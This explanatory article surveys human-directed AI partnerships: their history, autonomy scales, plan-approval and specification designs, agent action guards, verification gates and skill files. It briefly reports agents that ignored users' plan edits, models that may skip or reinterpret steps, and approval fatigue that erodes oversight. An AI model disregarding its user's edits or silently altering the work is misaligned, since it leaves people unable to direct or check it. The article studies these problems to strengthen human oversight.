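# Human-directed AI: partnerships in which a practitioner directs stored knowledge and an AI puts it to work

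## What is a human-directed partnership with AI?

In a human-directed partnership with AI, a person sets the aim and standards for a piece of work and an AI system does most of it. The person is a practitioner, someone with working knowledge of the field, such as a nurse, a tax adviser or a building surveyor. The AI draws on stored knowledge, which is expertise recorded in rules, notes, recordings or written procedures. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a new instruction for each step. Advocates offer human-directed partnerships as an alternative to agents that choose and pursue goals with little human involvement.

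The practitioner sets the intent: what to achieve, within which limits, and what counts as done. She also selects the knowledge that applies and judges the result. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) credits people with strength in the practitioner's part of the work, namely contextual knowledge, difficult cases, accountability and deciding when to override an AI's output. It credits AI with speed, scale, consistency and finding information. Stored knowledge supplies the method, so one expert's way of working can be applied to cases the expert never sees. The AI carries out the intent through steps, methods and actions.

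Suppose a surveyor who has inspected damp in old houses for twenty years writes down how she does it. One step in her procedure is to check the height of the soil outside before recommending any treatment if a wall is wettest near the floor and drier higher up. For that step to affect a house, someone or something has to notice that the readings from a particular kitchen fit the pattern, work out which outside wall belongs to that kitchen, find a photograph that shows the soil, compare the soil's height with the floor's, and write the finding into a report. To "animate" knowledge is to interpret a general instruction for the case at hand and act on the interpretation.

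Ordinary computer programs also carry out written procedures, but only for cases that a programmer foresaw. A program written to take a number for the soil height will stop if it is given a photograph. A language model can usually carry on, but it can also misread the photograph or apply the line to a wall where it does not hold, which a program that has stopped cannot do. So the AI in such a partnership supplies some judgement as well as labour, even when the procedure is entirely the surveyor's. How much judgement it supplies depends partly on how she has written the procedure down, for instance as a skill file, which an agent loads when a task needs it.

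### Origins in the 1960s

The division of labour is much older than language models. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set goals and criteria, form hypotheses and evaluate results. Computers would do the "routinizable" work in between, such as searching, calculating, plotting and simulating. People would also handle the rare events that no program covered.

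Licklider's case rested partly on a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he logged what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds seeing what he needed to know. He admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they involved. If that is typical, a machine that takes over clerical work also lets a person set a wider range of aims.

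Licklider distinguished symbiosis from automation that had fallen short. In the big information and control systems of his day, the remaining operators mostly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and they were there "more to help than to be helped". He also did not expect symbiosis to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone might come to dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the latter period might be ten years or 500.

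The engineer Engelbart (1962) added the stored knowledge in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, and he illustrated this with an imaginary architect working at a screen. The architect enters the slab, the walls and the window positions, and a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", redraws the building. When the architect checks whether glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road above, the clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The design and the reasoning behind it are then stored on a tape, which another architect, a builder or the client can load into their own clerk, explore and annotate.

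Yet the tape still needed a person to work through it. That person supplied what Engelbart called the executive capability, which consists of planning, selecting and supervising. In his example, writing a memo takes planning, developing the subject matter, composing, producing a copy and distributing it. Someone can have all of these abilities and still produce no memo unless something calls on them in the right order and at the right time. Engelbart held that all of a person's methodology is part of the executive capability, and that this capability comes from a trained human's habits, rules of thumb, learned methods and intuition. An AI that puts a procedure to work takes over a good part of this capability. That is probably the biggest change since 1962, and it makes it harder to say who is in charge when a surveyor works with an AI than when the architect worked with his clerk.

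### Directing, approving and watching

Calling a system an agent does not settle whether a human directs it. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term has no widely accepted definition and that leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks", which leaves open who decides what the task is and when it is finished. An agent in Anthropic's sense can therefore be the AI in a human-directed partnership. A fully autonomous agent does not fit that role, because after the initial request it makes its own plan, applies its own standard of a good result and deals with obstacles alone.

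The vagueness has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users hesitated to prompt an agent because they could not tell how far it would act on what they typed. Some also misunderstood when they needed to take over.

Discussions of human control often use the phrase "human in the loop" for a person whose input or approval a system requires while it runs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to several fields that gave this person different jobs. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, people's responses were used for further training. Someone using an AI agent today may be doing all three at once while trying to get their own work done.

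A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, but the system runs without waiting for her, even if she looks away.

Neither phrase identifies who set the aim. A clerk can be in the loop, clicking "approve" all day, while others designed the process and chose its purpose. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which agents send one request after another until users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A person who directs has made her main decisions before any requests arrive, and has a standard to judge them by. She may still be in the loop or on it. The surveyor might insist on signing every damp report, or let routine ones go out and read a sample. In both cases she sets the aim, the limits and the test of a finished report.

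Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, offers a practical way to tell these situations apart: look at who frames the problem, who can redirect the work, and who answers for the outcome. Where a human does all of this with AI assistance, he calls the arrangement a Centaur, a word that chess players used for teams of a person and an engine. Where the AI drives the work and people supervise, handle exceptions or carry formal accountability, he calls it a Minotaur. Two of his examples come from hospitals. A hospital leader who consults AI forecasts and then allocates capacity on her own judgement is in a Centaur. Clinicians who keep a limited override over an AI triage system that sets the default priorities are in a Minotaur. (Researchers who study office work tend to use "centaur" more narrowly, for someone who keeps control of both what is done and how, and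 uses AI for chosen parts. A centaur in that sense hands over less than the practitioner in a human-directed partnership.)

More worryingly, Jadad observes that one arrangement can turn into the other without anyone deciding to change it. As the system becomes more capable, people challenge it less, while the job titles, committees and sign-offs stay the same. A signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone is directing the work. Under his framework, an outsider would learn more by checking whether the person has recently changed the course of the work. The framework is conceptual, and he does not measure how often this drift occurs.

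### Scales of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an AI decides and does without a person's decision or approval. The best-known scale for grading it comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting. From level 7 it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterward at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

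Approving is level 5, and a human on the loop is at about level 6 or 7. A human-directed partnership spans several levels. The AI works at levels 2 to 4 on the matters the practitioner keeps for herself, offering options or a recommendation, and at level 7 or 8 on the steps she has handed over. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT were developing an undersea manipulator arm that combined levels in this way. Its operator could record a routine for unscrewing a nut, save it under a button, and have the computer adapt it to the arm's current position. The computer turned the nut, pulled, and turned again if it detected resistance, without needing approval for each turn. The operator had chosen the job and recorded the method, and could take back control at any moment.

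One remedy is to grade the parts of a task separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Human-directed designs are highly automated in acquisition, analysis and action, and less so in decision. This fits better, but the decision function includes choices of very different importance. The surveyor wants to decide whether to recommend tearing out a wall, but has no interest in deciding which folder of photographs to open first.

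*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the scale now most closely fitted to AI agents, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. The paper illustrates every level with the same agent, using the same model and tools, and the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | Division of the work | What happens to the request |
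|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans; the agent helps when called on | The user searches and reads, while the agent suggests queries, summarises reports and completes code |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's draft plan, hands over the reading, and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis |
| Consultant | The agent leads; the user gives feedback and direction | The user comments on the plan and the findings, and the agent revises them |
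| Approver | The agent leads and stops only when blocked or before consequential actions | The agent picks the datasets and a report format, then asks for login details and a yes to the format |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user has a log and an off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

Human-directed partnerships mostly fall under the collaborator and consultant levels. An operator still does too much of the work herself, and an approver no longer shapes the plan. An observer has even less power than a human on the loop usually does, since she can stop the agent but cannot correct it. Licklider thought people should be responsible for the hypotheses, which holds at the collaborator level but not at the consultant level, where the agent's own plan includes forming the research questions.

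The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's in-house agents by risk, adopts these roles and calls for stricter governance at each higher level.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one that runs calculations unattended in the background has high autonomy. If they are right, a developer who builds a stronger model need not move the user down the table. They acknowledge that involving the user can sometimes make the result worse, for example when the material is too complex for her to follow, though the developer can still choose to keep her involved.

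Mitchell and colleagues object that formal accounts of the user's changing role leave out the mental effort each role demands. An approver has to judge every step as an expert would while keeping track of a plan she did not make, so approving may be among the hardest roles to do well, even though it looks like little work in a formal account.

The scales have another gap, which matters more for human-directed designs. They all measure what the person does once the system has options to offer or work under way, and none measures what she decided beforehand. If the surveyor spends a month writing her procedure and standards, and the AI then produces reports without contacting her, she is an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale, although she made most of the choices that matter in those reports. Someone who approves two hundred steps a day for an agent counts as more involved than the surveyor,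 even if the agent's aims and methods came from elsewhere.

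## How can a person's intent be kept apart from the AI's execution?

Designs that separate intent from execution put something between the person and the AI's actions, such as a plan, a specification or a checkpoint. They differ in how much the person writes, how much the AI fills in, and when the work comes back to the person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, counts the aim, the choice of approach and the test of a finished job as planning decisions, and which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run as execution decisions. People typically make most of the planning decisions and Claude most of the execution decisions. But the line between the two is blurred, because the choice of approach is partly a question of method.

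### Approving a plan before the AI acts

In the simplest design, the person writes a request, the AI drafts a plan, and the AI carries it out only after the person has edited or approved it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied this design with everyday tasks such as planning a trip or exchanging currency. GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, wrote a step-by-step plan. The user corrected it, and the model then turned the steps into actions one at a time in a simulated environment.

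Reviewing the agent's plan asks little of the person, and she can reject a bad approach before the agent acts on it. However, the agent has already framed the work by the time she sees the plan, and a missing step is harder to notice than a bad one. Each step is also only a sentence or two, and the agent may make dozens of smaller choices in carrying it out.

### Working from a written specification

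A person can instead make most of her decisions before the AI starts. She writes a specification, which may run to several pages and contain goals, limits, examples and tests. The AI then plans the work and decides whatever the specification leaves open, sometimes working for several hours. She regains control at any check-ins she has written into the specification, and otherwise when the work is finished.

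Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied how people write project briefs. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all experienced with AI agents. Each chose a project that would take a new team member a few months, then spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, in varying order. They then interviewed the participants.

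Participants' briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for a colleague. They gave the colleague a direction and left the route open, which Petridis and colleagues compare to handing over a compass, but they prescribed the route for the AI. All 16 specified its outputs in detail, half listed the sources it should consult, and many told it when to stop. One participant, who wanted a literature review, told the AI to wait for her approval of the search criteria before searching.

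They wrote this way because they expected the AI to follow instructions literally and "steamroll right ahead" when an instruction was doubtful. They did not especially like doing it. Several wanted an AI that would question the project first, partly because people are often unsure what they want at the start. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the AI produce a rough draft, or run a miniature version of the whole job, to give the person something concrete to react to.

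Nobody gave these briefs to an AI, so the study shows what experienced users believe an AI needs, not whether the longer briefs work better. People may write looser briefs as models improve.

A specification can also grow during the work. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that asks the programmer for design decisions as they come up, keeps them in a record she can edit, and links them to the code. The extra interruptions are meant to stop her from passively reading through plans that the agent wrote.

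### The practitioner as planner

tianpan.co's *The Inverted Agent* argues for giving the person the whole plan. She writes a list of named steps, which she can reorder, split or delete. When she runs a step, the model carries it out with the earlier results in view and then stops. It may suggest what to do next, but the suggestion stays out of the plan unless she adds it. Control therefore returns after every step.

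The essay's intended users are lawyers, doctors and engineers dealing with an outage, who are responsible for the outcome and know things that aren't in any file. A legal brief with the wrong structure of argument can lose the case even if every paragraph is well written. These users want to decide the plan themselves and delegate only the typing.

The design is slower and costs more than an autonomous agent, because a person must review every result and the model must reread the context at each step. The essay argues that the fair comparison is with a lawyer who types every paragraph herself. It also warns that a model may reinterpret a step, merge two steps, or skip one that seems unnecessary. A developer who checks only the quality of the final result would miss this, so the tests have to measure whether the model did each step as written. The essay claims that professionals who refused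 autonomous tools adopt this kind, but gives no figures. A practitioner who plans every step also does much of the work herself, so the arrangement is close to a centaur in the narrow sense.

### Planning together

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user and the agent plan together. The user types a task. If the task is unclear, the lead agent asks a question. Otherwise it drafts a list of steps in plain language and assigns each step to an agent that browses, writes code or handles files. The user can rewrite the steps or ask for changes, and the work begins only when she accepts the plan. While the agents work, she can pause them, take over the browser and hand it back. If the lead agent concludes that the plan has failed, it drafts a new one, which she must also approve.

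Such a plan lets her add knowledge the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The task is clear, but the agent may plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger.

A separate guard checks for risky actions. Developers label each type of action in advance. Irreversible actions, such as uploading a file, always require the user's approval, while harmless ones, such as scrolling, never do. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, another language model determines whether approval is needed.

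Mozannar and colleagues measured how much a user's help improved the system's accuracy by having a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The system, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3 per cent correctly by itself and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. It asked for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the design, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, when the system had none. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which would probably gain less from the same help.

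Twelve people then tried the prototype. Many edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their own preferences, but three found that the agent did not follow their changes. One noticed that the agent was getting aquarium ticket prices from somewhere other than the aquarium's website, but decided to trust it anyway. An editable plan lets a person direct the work only if she uses it. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* page describes a newer version that runs smaller models on consumer hardware and keeps both the shared planning and the guard.

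In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, a framework from Microsoft Research Asia, Wang and Lu propose a lasting, shared record that the user can edit. This record, which they call the "process", contains the goal and its assumptions, the workflow, the available operations, the working files, and reflections on whether any of this should change. It sits between the interface, where the user states her intent, and the models and tools that carry it out. She can change the goal or the test of success, rearrange the steps, or shift attention to another part of the problem. Wang and Lu argue that current agents keep the plan mostly internal, so a user who changes her mind halfway has nothing to edit and often has to start again. They acknowledge that the record takes effort to maintain and may impose structure too early on exploratory work. The framework is conceptual, and they do not test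 it.

### Gates that stay closed

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) put the barrier after the AI's work. They write about scientific research, where an AI can produce in moments an analysis that takes an expert days to check. If someone builds on the analysis before checking it, the unfinished checking becomes what Celik and Al-Hashimi call verification debt.

The researcher frames the question, decides where the project needs gates (points where work stops for checking), and names who must check what. Between gates, the AI can propose claims, write code and run analyses. At a gate, a qualified person checks the results on which the next stage depends, or the person accountable for the project explicitly accepts that some remain unchecked. In the simplest example, a researcher's claim rests on an assumption that came from an AI, and someone has checked both. The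 AI then proposes a second claim based on the first, and its test is scheduled but not yet run. The project can't pass the gate until the researcher runs that test. If somebody later revises the assumption, everything that depended on it goes back for review. Results outside the researcher's field go to another reviewer. Even a machine-checked proof needs a person to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

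Letting someone accept debt is sensible, since no project could verify everything. It is also the scheme's weak point, because people under a deadline could start accepting debt as automatically as they approve anything else. Celik and Al-Hashimi have not yet tried the scheme on a research team.

### A month-end reconciliation

Anthropic's example of expertise is an accountant with no experience of Python. She can still spell out for Claude the rules that a reconciliation script has to follow, and she spots a month-end case that it gets wrong. Reconciliation is routine accounting work. Damarapati (2026), a certified public accountant writing in *AI Tool Review*, describes matching invoices against contracts, flagging differences and producing a summary in the last week of every month. In ICAEW's *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams*, an agent matches invoices to orders and receipts,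 and the accountant deals only with the exceptions.

Suppose the accountant gives the agent four rules for September:

- Match every September invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record.
- Accept a difference of up to £5 between invoice and order, and flag anything larger.
- Never match one delivery to two invoices.
- List every invoice that has no match, and write nothing off.

The agent chooses how to read the spreadsheets, how to match supplier names that differ only in "Ltd" and "Limited", what order to compare the records in and how to lay out the summary. It finds September's invoices by selecting the rows with an invoice date in September.

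A packaging firm delivered £8,400 of boxes on 30 September and dated its invoice 2 October. The script leaves the delivery out, and it flags no exception because the October invoice never entered the comparison. The accountant notices that a firm that delivers every month is missing from the summary. The boxes had arrived, so the company owed the money in September and that month's accounts must include it. Without having read any of the code, she tells the agent to add every delivery up to 30 September that has no invoice yet.

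If she had worked by approving a plan, the plan would probably have been to load the files, select September's invoices, match them and list the exceptions. She would have had little reason to object, since these steps repeat her own rules. The second step doesn't state the choice of date, so she could only have caught the mistake in the finished summary.

As the planner, she would have run the selection as a separate step and looked at the list of suppliers before any matching began. A missing name is easier to see on a short list. She might also have included a step for goods without an invoice from the start, because handling them is part of how she closes a month. Checking every step takes time, but the same script can run again in October, so she does most of the checking only once.

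### When a method settles the aim

The choice of a date column decided which month a debt belonged to, which is an accounting question even though the choice looks like execution. Programmers have long known this problem. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued against the view that a specification should be complete before anyone starts to build. One of their examples is a stack, a store from which a program always removes the most recent item first. If the programmer implements it as an array, it may hold only a fixed number of items, so a decision about storage changes what the program can do. They also noted that building a program can add to its aims. A programmer who reuses an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may decide to give users some of the routine's other features too.

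The stakes are higher if a farmer asks an agent for the best yield from a field and the agent can choose between three levels of fertiliser and irrigation.

| Plan | Yield per hectare | Cost per hectare | Yield per £ spent | Profit per hectare at £180 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 tonnes | £400 | 12.5 kg | £500 |
| Medium | 7 tonnes | £700 | 10 kg | £560 |
| Heavy | 8 tonnes | £1,000 | 8 kg | £440 |

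An agent that maximises yield per hectare picks the heavy plan, while one that maximises yield per unit of cost picks the light plan. Neither plan makes the farmer the most money. "Best yield" could mean either measure, so the choice between them can look like a technical detail.

In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026), language-model agents manage a crop through a season. Their objective is mainly to maximise yield and secondarily to avoid unnecessary use of resources, with an explicit weight, λ, setting how much the second aim counts. If the objective for the farmer's field is the yield minus λ times the cost, then λ is the amount of crop he would give up to save a pound. At λ = 0 the agent picks the heavy plan. At 1/180 of a tonne per pound, which matches the grain price in the table, it picks the medium one, and above 1/150 the light one. Whoever sets λ therefore decides which plan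 the farmer gets. He also cannot rely on catching a bad choice in the results, as the accountant did, because the yield is only known at harvest and nobody can take fertiliser back out of the soil.

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) lists three ways intent gets lost when it is turned into an objective. The objective may omit a limit or a trade-off, use a poor proxy for the goal, or ignore the conditions in which people will use the system. An incomplete objective can also give quite different solutions similar scores. Something in the AI's method, rather than the person's stated intent, then determines which solution is chosen.

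One remedy is to show people the choices they have left open. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested SIDECAR, a system that extracts the main agent's decisions and presents them to the user. One participant said it revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". It worked less well for a designer who does not code. SIDECAR pointed out genuine gaps in an algorithm her application used, but she did not consider them relevant. Wording probably matters a lot. The accountant might not care if an agent asked her which date column to filter on, but she would answer at once if it asked whether goods that arrive in September and are invoiced in October count as September's.

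A more radical response is to let the AI revise the aim. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* starts from the premise that scientists' numerical objectives may be imperfect proxies for what they want. One group of agents therefore studies the results, proposes new objectives and turns them into scoring functions, which guide a separate search for solutions. The new objectives may well be better, but a scientist who uses such a system directs it only to the extent that she reviews them.

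### Stating preferences or showing them

If people struggle to write down what they want, an AI might learn more from their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices in an online experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Participants could earn money from the AI's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the earlier choices and another the written instructions, and counted how often each correctly predicted the new choices.

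The AI with the past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the AI with the written instructions, at 71 per cent. Both did better than an AI with no information about the person, which was right 65 per cent of the time. Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided the choices came from the harder questions.

The problem seems to lie in how people write their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, an AI that followed them reached 73 per cent. Claude's versions were about six times as long as the participants' own. The gap was also widest for people whose choices depart from the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to a larger but risky one, then switch when the chances of both shrink by the same factor. Such a preference is hard to put into a sentence,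 though it shows in the person's choices.

The averages hide a lot of variation between participants. Past choices worked better for 46 per cent and instructions for 28 per cent, with no difference for the rest. Participants were also poor judges of which suited them. Where the two AIs differed in accuracy, 56 per cent of participants handed their decisions to the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

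The results were similar with GPT-5.4, except when an AI received both kinds of information and they conflicted. In those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent. A person who supplies both rules and examples without deciding which should take priority may therefore get different decisions from different models.

It is unclear how far this applies to skilled work. Few people have a worked-out policy on lotteries, while an accountant has professional rules she can state. Past choices also include mistakes, and an agent cannot learn from them a limit that has never come up. She would probably do best to give the agent her rules together with several old reconciliations she has corrected, and to say which takes priority.

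### Dividing the work by task and knowledge

Any of these designs can be applied too widely. A step-by-step plan, for example, is wasted on a trivial job. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, propose deciding task by task who does the work. An orchestrator, which may be a person or an AI, assigns each task to a person, an AI or both, based on whether the task is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. It also considers what knowledge the company has recorded: past data, facts and definitions, predictions, rules about what is allowed, and procedures.

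The first example is inspecting paint on car parts. The company has thousands of annotated examples, the only outcomes are accept and reject, and a mistake does little harm. The AI therefore decides and sorts the parts by itself. When a new type of part arrives, the AI continues but a person checks its decisions. Staff can also write down what counts as a defect, such as a scratch or missing paint, so that the AI doesn't rely only on old examples.

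The second example is the choice of a site for a new factory. Companies rarely make this choice, there are many possible sites, and a mistake is very costly. The relevant knowledge is scattered across national statistics, logistics models, tax rules and political developments. If the company has written down its criteria, the AI can screen locations and challenge people's reasoning, but people stay involved in the decision. Marx and colleagues argue against handing over the whole decision because AI lacks logical reasoning and because dealing with the parties involved takes a feel for social norms. The first reason has weakened considerably as models have improved.

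The factory's goal is probably less clear and measurable than they say, because someone has to decide how much extra tax political stability is worth. That weight works like λ in the farmer's field. If the AI applies the criteria to hundreds of sites and passes ten to the board, the weights have determined much of the decision before the board sees a map.

Marx and colleagues also want the AI to detect when its knowledge does not cover a case, then reduce its own authority and ask for help, but they have not built such a system. Detecting the gap seems feasible when a car part looks unlike any earlier one. It would have been harder with the accountant's script, because every row the script read looked normal and the problem was a row it never read. To catch that, the company needed someone who knew which suppliers deliver every month.

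## How is a practitioner's knowledge stored so that an AI can use it?

Since at least the 1940s, engineers have tried to record what skilled people know in a form that a machine can act on. Two early attempts, one with machinists and one with doctors, ran into problems that have recurred with AI agents.

### Recording a machinist's movements

A machinist cuts metal by turning cranks and levers, and judges the cut by eye, ear and touch. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric engineers in Schenectady, New York, built a system that recorded those movements while a machinist made one part, then repeated them to make more. The method, which became known as record playback, suited knowledge that a machinist could show but not explain, since he only had to make the part once.

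Record playback's rival was numerical control, which the US Air Force and MIT worked on from 1949 to 1959. Both systems stored movements on tape, but with numerical control a programmer calculated them from the blueprint, and could do so in an office without ever having cut metal. According to a reference article from EBSCO, record playback multiplied a machinist's value, while numerical control reduced the need for his skills.

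Numerical control won out over competing methods. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* that those methods were equally promising, and that managers rejected them because they left skilled workers in control of production. According to his *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the military spent $62 million just to develop numerical control, and the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. He attributed part of the trouble to planners who did not know how much skill machinists used and so thought the programming would be trivial.

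In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows disputed how far this argument goes. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that aerospace plants like those in the book, where programming and cutting were separate jobs, held under 10 per cent of numerically controlled machines. Most were in small job shops, where he saw "the opposite of deskilling". Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but did not accept that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Numerical control also had a technical advantage for the Air Force, because a program could describe curved aircraft surfaces that no machinist could cut accurately by hand.

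Kuttner's point probably matters most for AI. The same machine could give a machinist more control in a shop where he wrote the programs and less in a factory where somebody else wrote them.

Neither kind of tape held the machinist's reasons. If he slowed the cutter because he heard it chatter, record playback would slow it at the same point on the next piece, whether or not it chattered.

### Writing down a specialist's rules

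Expert systems stored reasons as if-then rules. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built one of the best known, MYCIN, which used several hundred rules to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. Under one rule, if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, then there is evidence with a weight of 0.7 (1 would be certainty) that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN combined the weights from different rules and could list the rules behind its advice when a doctor asked. In a 1979 evaluation, outside experts rated 65 per cent of its prescriptions acceptable, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best-rated of five Stanford specialists.

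Getting rules out of the specialists was the hard part. An engineer interviewed a doctor, turned the answers into rules, ran them on old cases, and went back to the doctor to ask why the program had gone wrong. Doctors tended to describe the textbook method and leave out exceptions they handled without thinking. A new rule that fixed one case could spoil another. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The rules also had to use a fixed vocabulary, so a doctor could not tell the program about anything its designers had not foreseen.

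A language model can work from ordinary prose without a fixed vocabulary, but it does not solve the problem of practitioners leaving out some of what they know.

### How a skill file works

A skill file begins with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. It may come in a folder with scripts the agent can run and reference documents it can read. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents load these parts in stages. At first an agent sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If it judges that one would help with the task, it loads the full instructions, and it opens the scripts and references as needed. An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills installed without using up the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

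A skill file for the surveyor who inspects damp might look like this:

```
name: damp-survey
description: Finds the cause of damp in houses built before 1919
  from meter readings and photographs. Use before recommending
  any treatment for a damp wall.
```

1. Run scripts/profile.py to average the readings by wall and height.
2. If a wall is wettest near the floor and drier higher up, find
   the level of the ground outside that wall.
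3. If the ground is less than 150 mm below the inside floor,
   recommend lowering it and measuring again after six months.
   Do not recommend chemical injection.
4. If no photograph shows the ground, ask for one. Never guess.
5. If the floor is timber, read references/timber.md.
```

Suppose a colleague sends the agent 40 readings and 12 photographs from an 1890s terraced house and asks how to treat a wet kitchen wall. The request fits the description, so the agent loads the instructions and runs the script. The kitchen wall averages 27 near the floor, 21 at half a metre and 13 at head height, so step 2 applies. The agent matches the kitchen window to one in a photograph of the garden, which shows a flower bed below the window that reaches the sill of the back door. The instructions do not mention flower beds, but the agent treats the bed as ground, judges it to be level with the inside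 floor, and recommends digging it out and measuring again in six months.

Another photograph shows a white crust of salt on the plaster. An old leak can leave salt behind, and it makes an electrical meter read high even on a dry wall. The surveyor would have tested a sample of plaster before trusting the readings, but she does this so habitually that she forgot to write it down. The agent may know about salts from its training and mention them, or it may just follow the five steps. A colleague who knows about damp might notice the omission, but one who relies on the file probably would not.

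An agent can also fail to load the right file. If the file's description were just "house surveys", the agent might ignore the file when somebody asks about a wet wall. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) measures this by comparing runs where a person picks the relevant skills with runs where the agent must choose from a library. A skill that is only roughly right for a task can still be useful if the agent adapts it first. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, finding and refining skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

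### A library that interviews practitioners

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab runs the Law Skills Hub, an openly licensed collection of skills for law students and teachers. It starts from the premise that an agent asked to fix a résumé produces something like the average résumé on the web, without drawing on a careers adviser's twenty years of experience. Staff therefore sit with experienced practitioners, record what they do, and turn the record into a skill, a process they compare to journalism or archival fieldwork. For instance, a skill for coaching a student through a public-interest résumé contains the adviser's steps and templates, along with things she would not do.

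The lab refuses to publish skills that write essays or exam answers, because it wants the user to do the thinking. It also publishes everything as plain text under version control. People already pass skills around as zip files, and a user without technical knowledge cannot easily tell what a zip file contains or whether its code is safe to run.

The lab calls the hub a hypothesis. It does not yet know, for example, whether to keep advice for private-sector clerkships and public-interest fellowships, which differs, in one branching skill or split it into separate skills. The lab has decided to keep some knowledge out of the hub because it is inseparable from the relationship in which someone teaches it, and writing it down "would flatten it".

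### Do skill files help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of skills on tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. An agent attempts each task without skills and again with skills that people wrote or selected, and a fixed program marks each result as pass or fail. The skills must cover a whole class of problems and cannot contain answers to the task.

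In the February 2026 version of the paper, skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points across 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and agent software. In the current version, which has 87 tasks and 18 combinations, the average gain is 16.6 points, ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 depending on the combination. A weaker model with skills can outperform a stronger one without them. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9 per cent of tasks with skills, while its successor, M3, passed 29.7 per cent without them.

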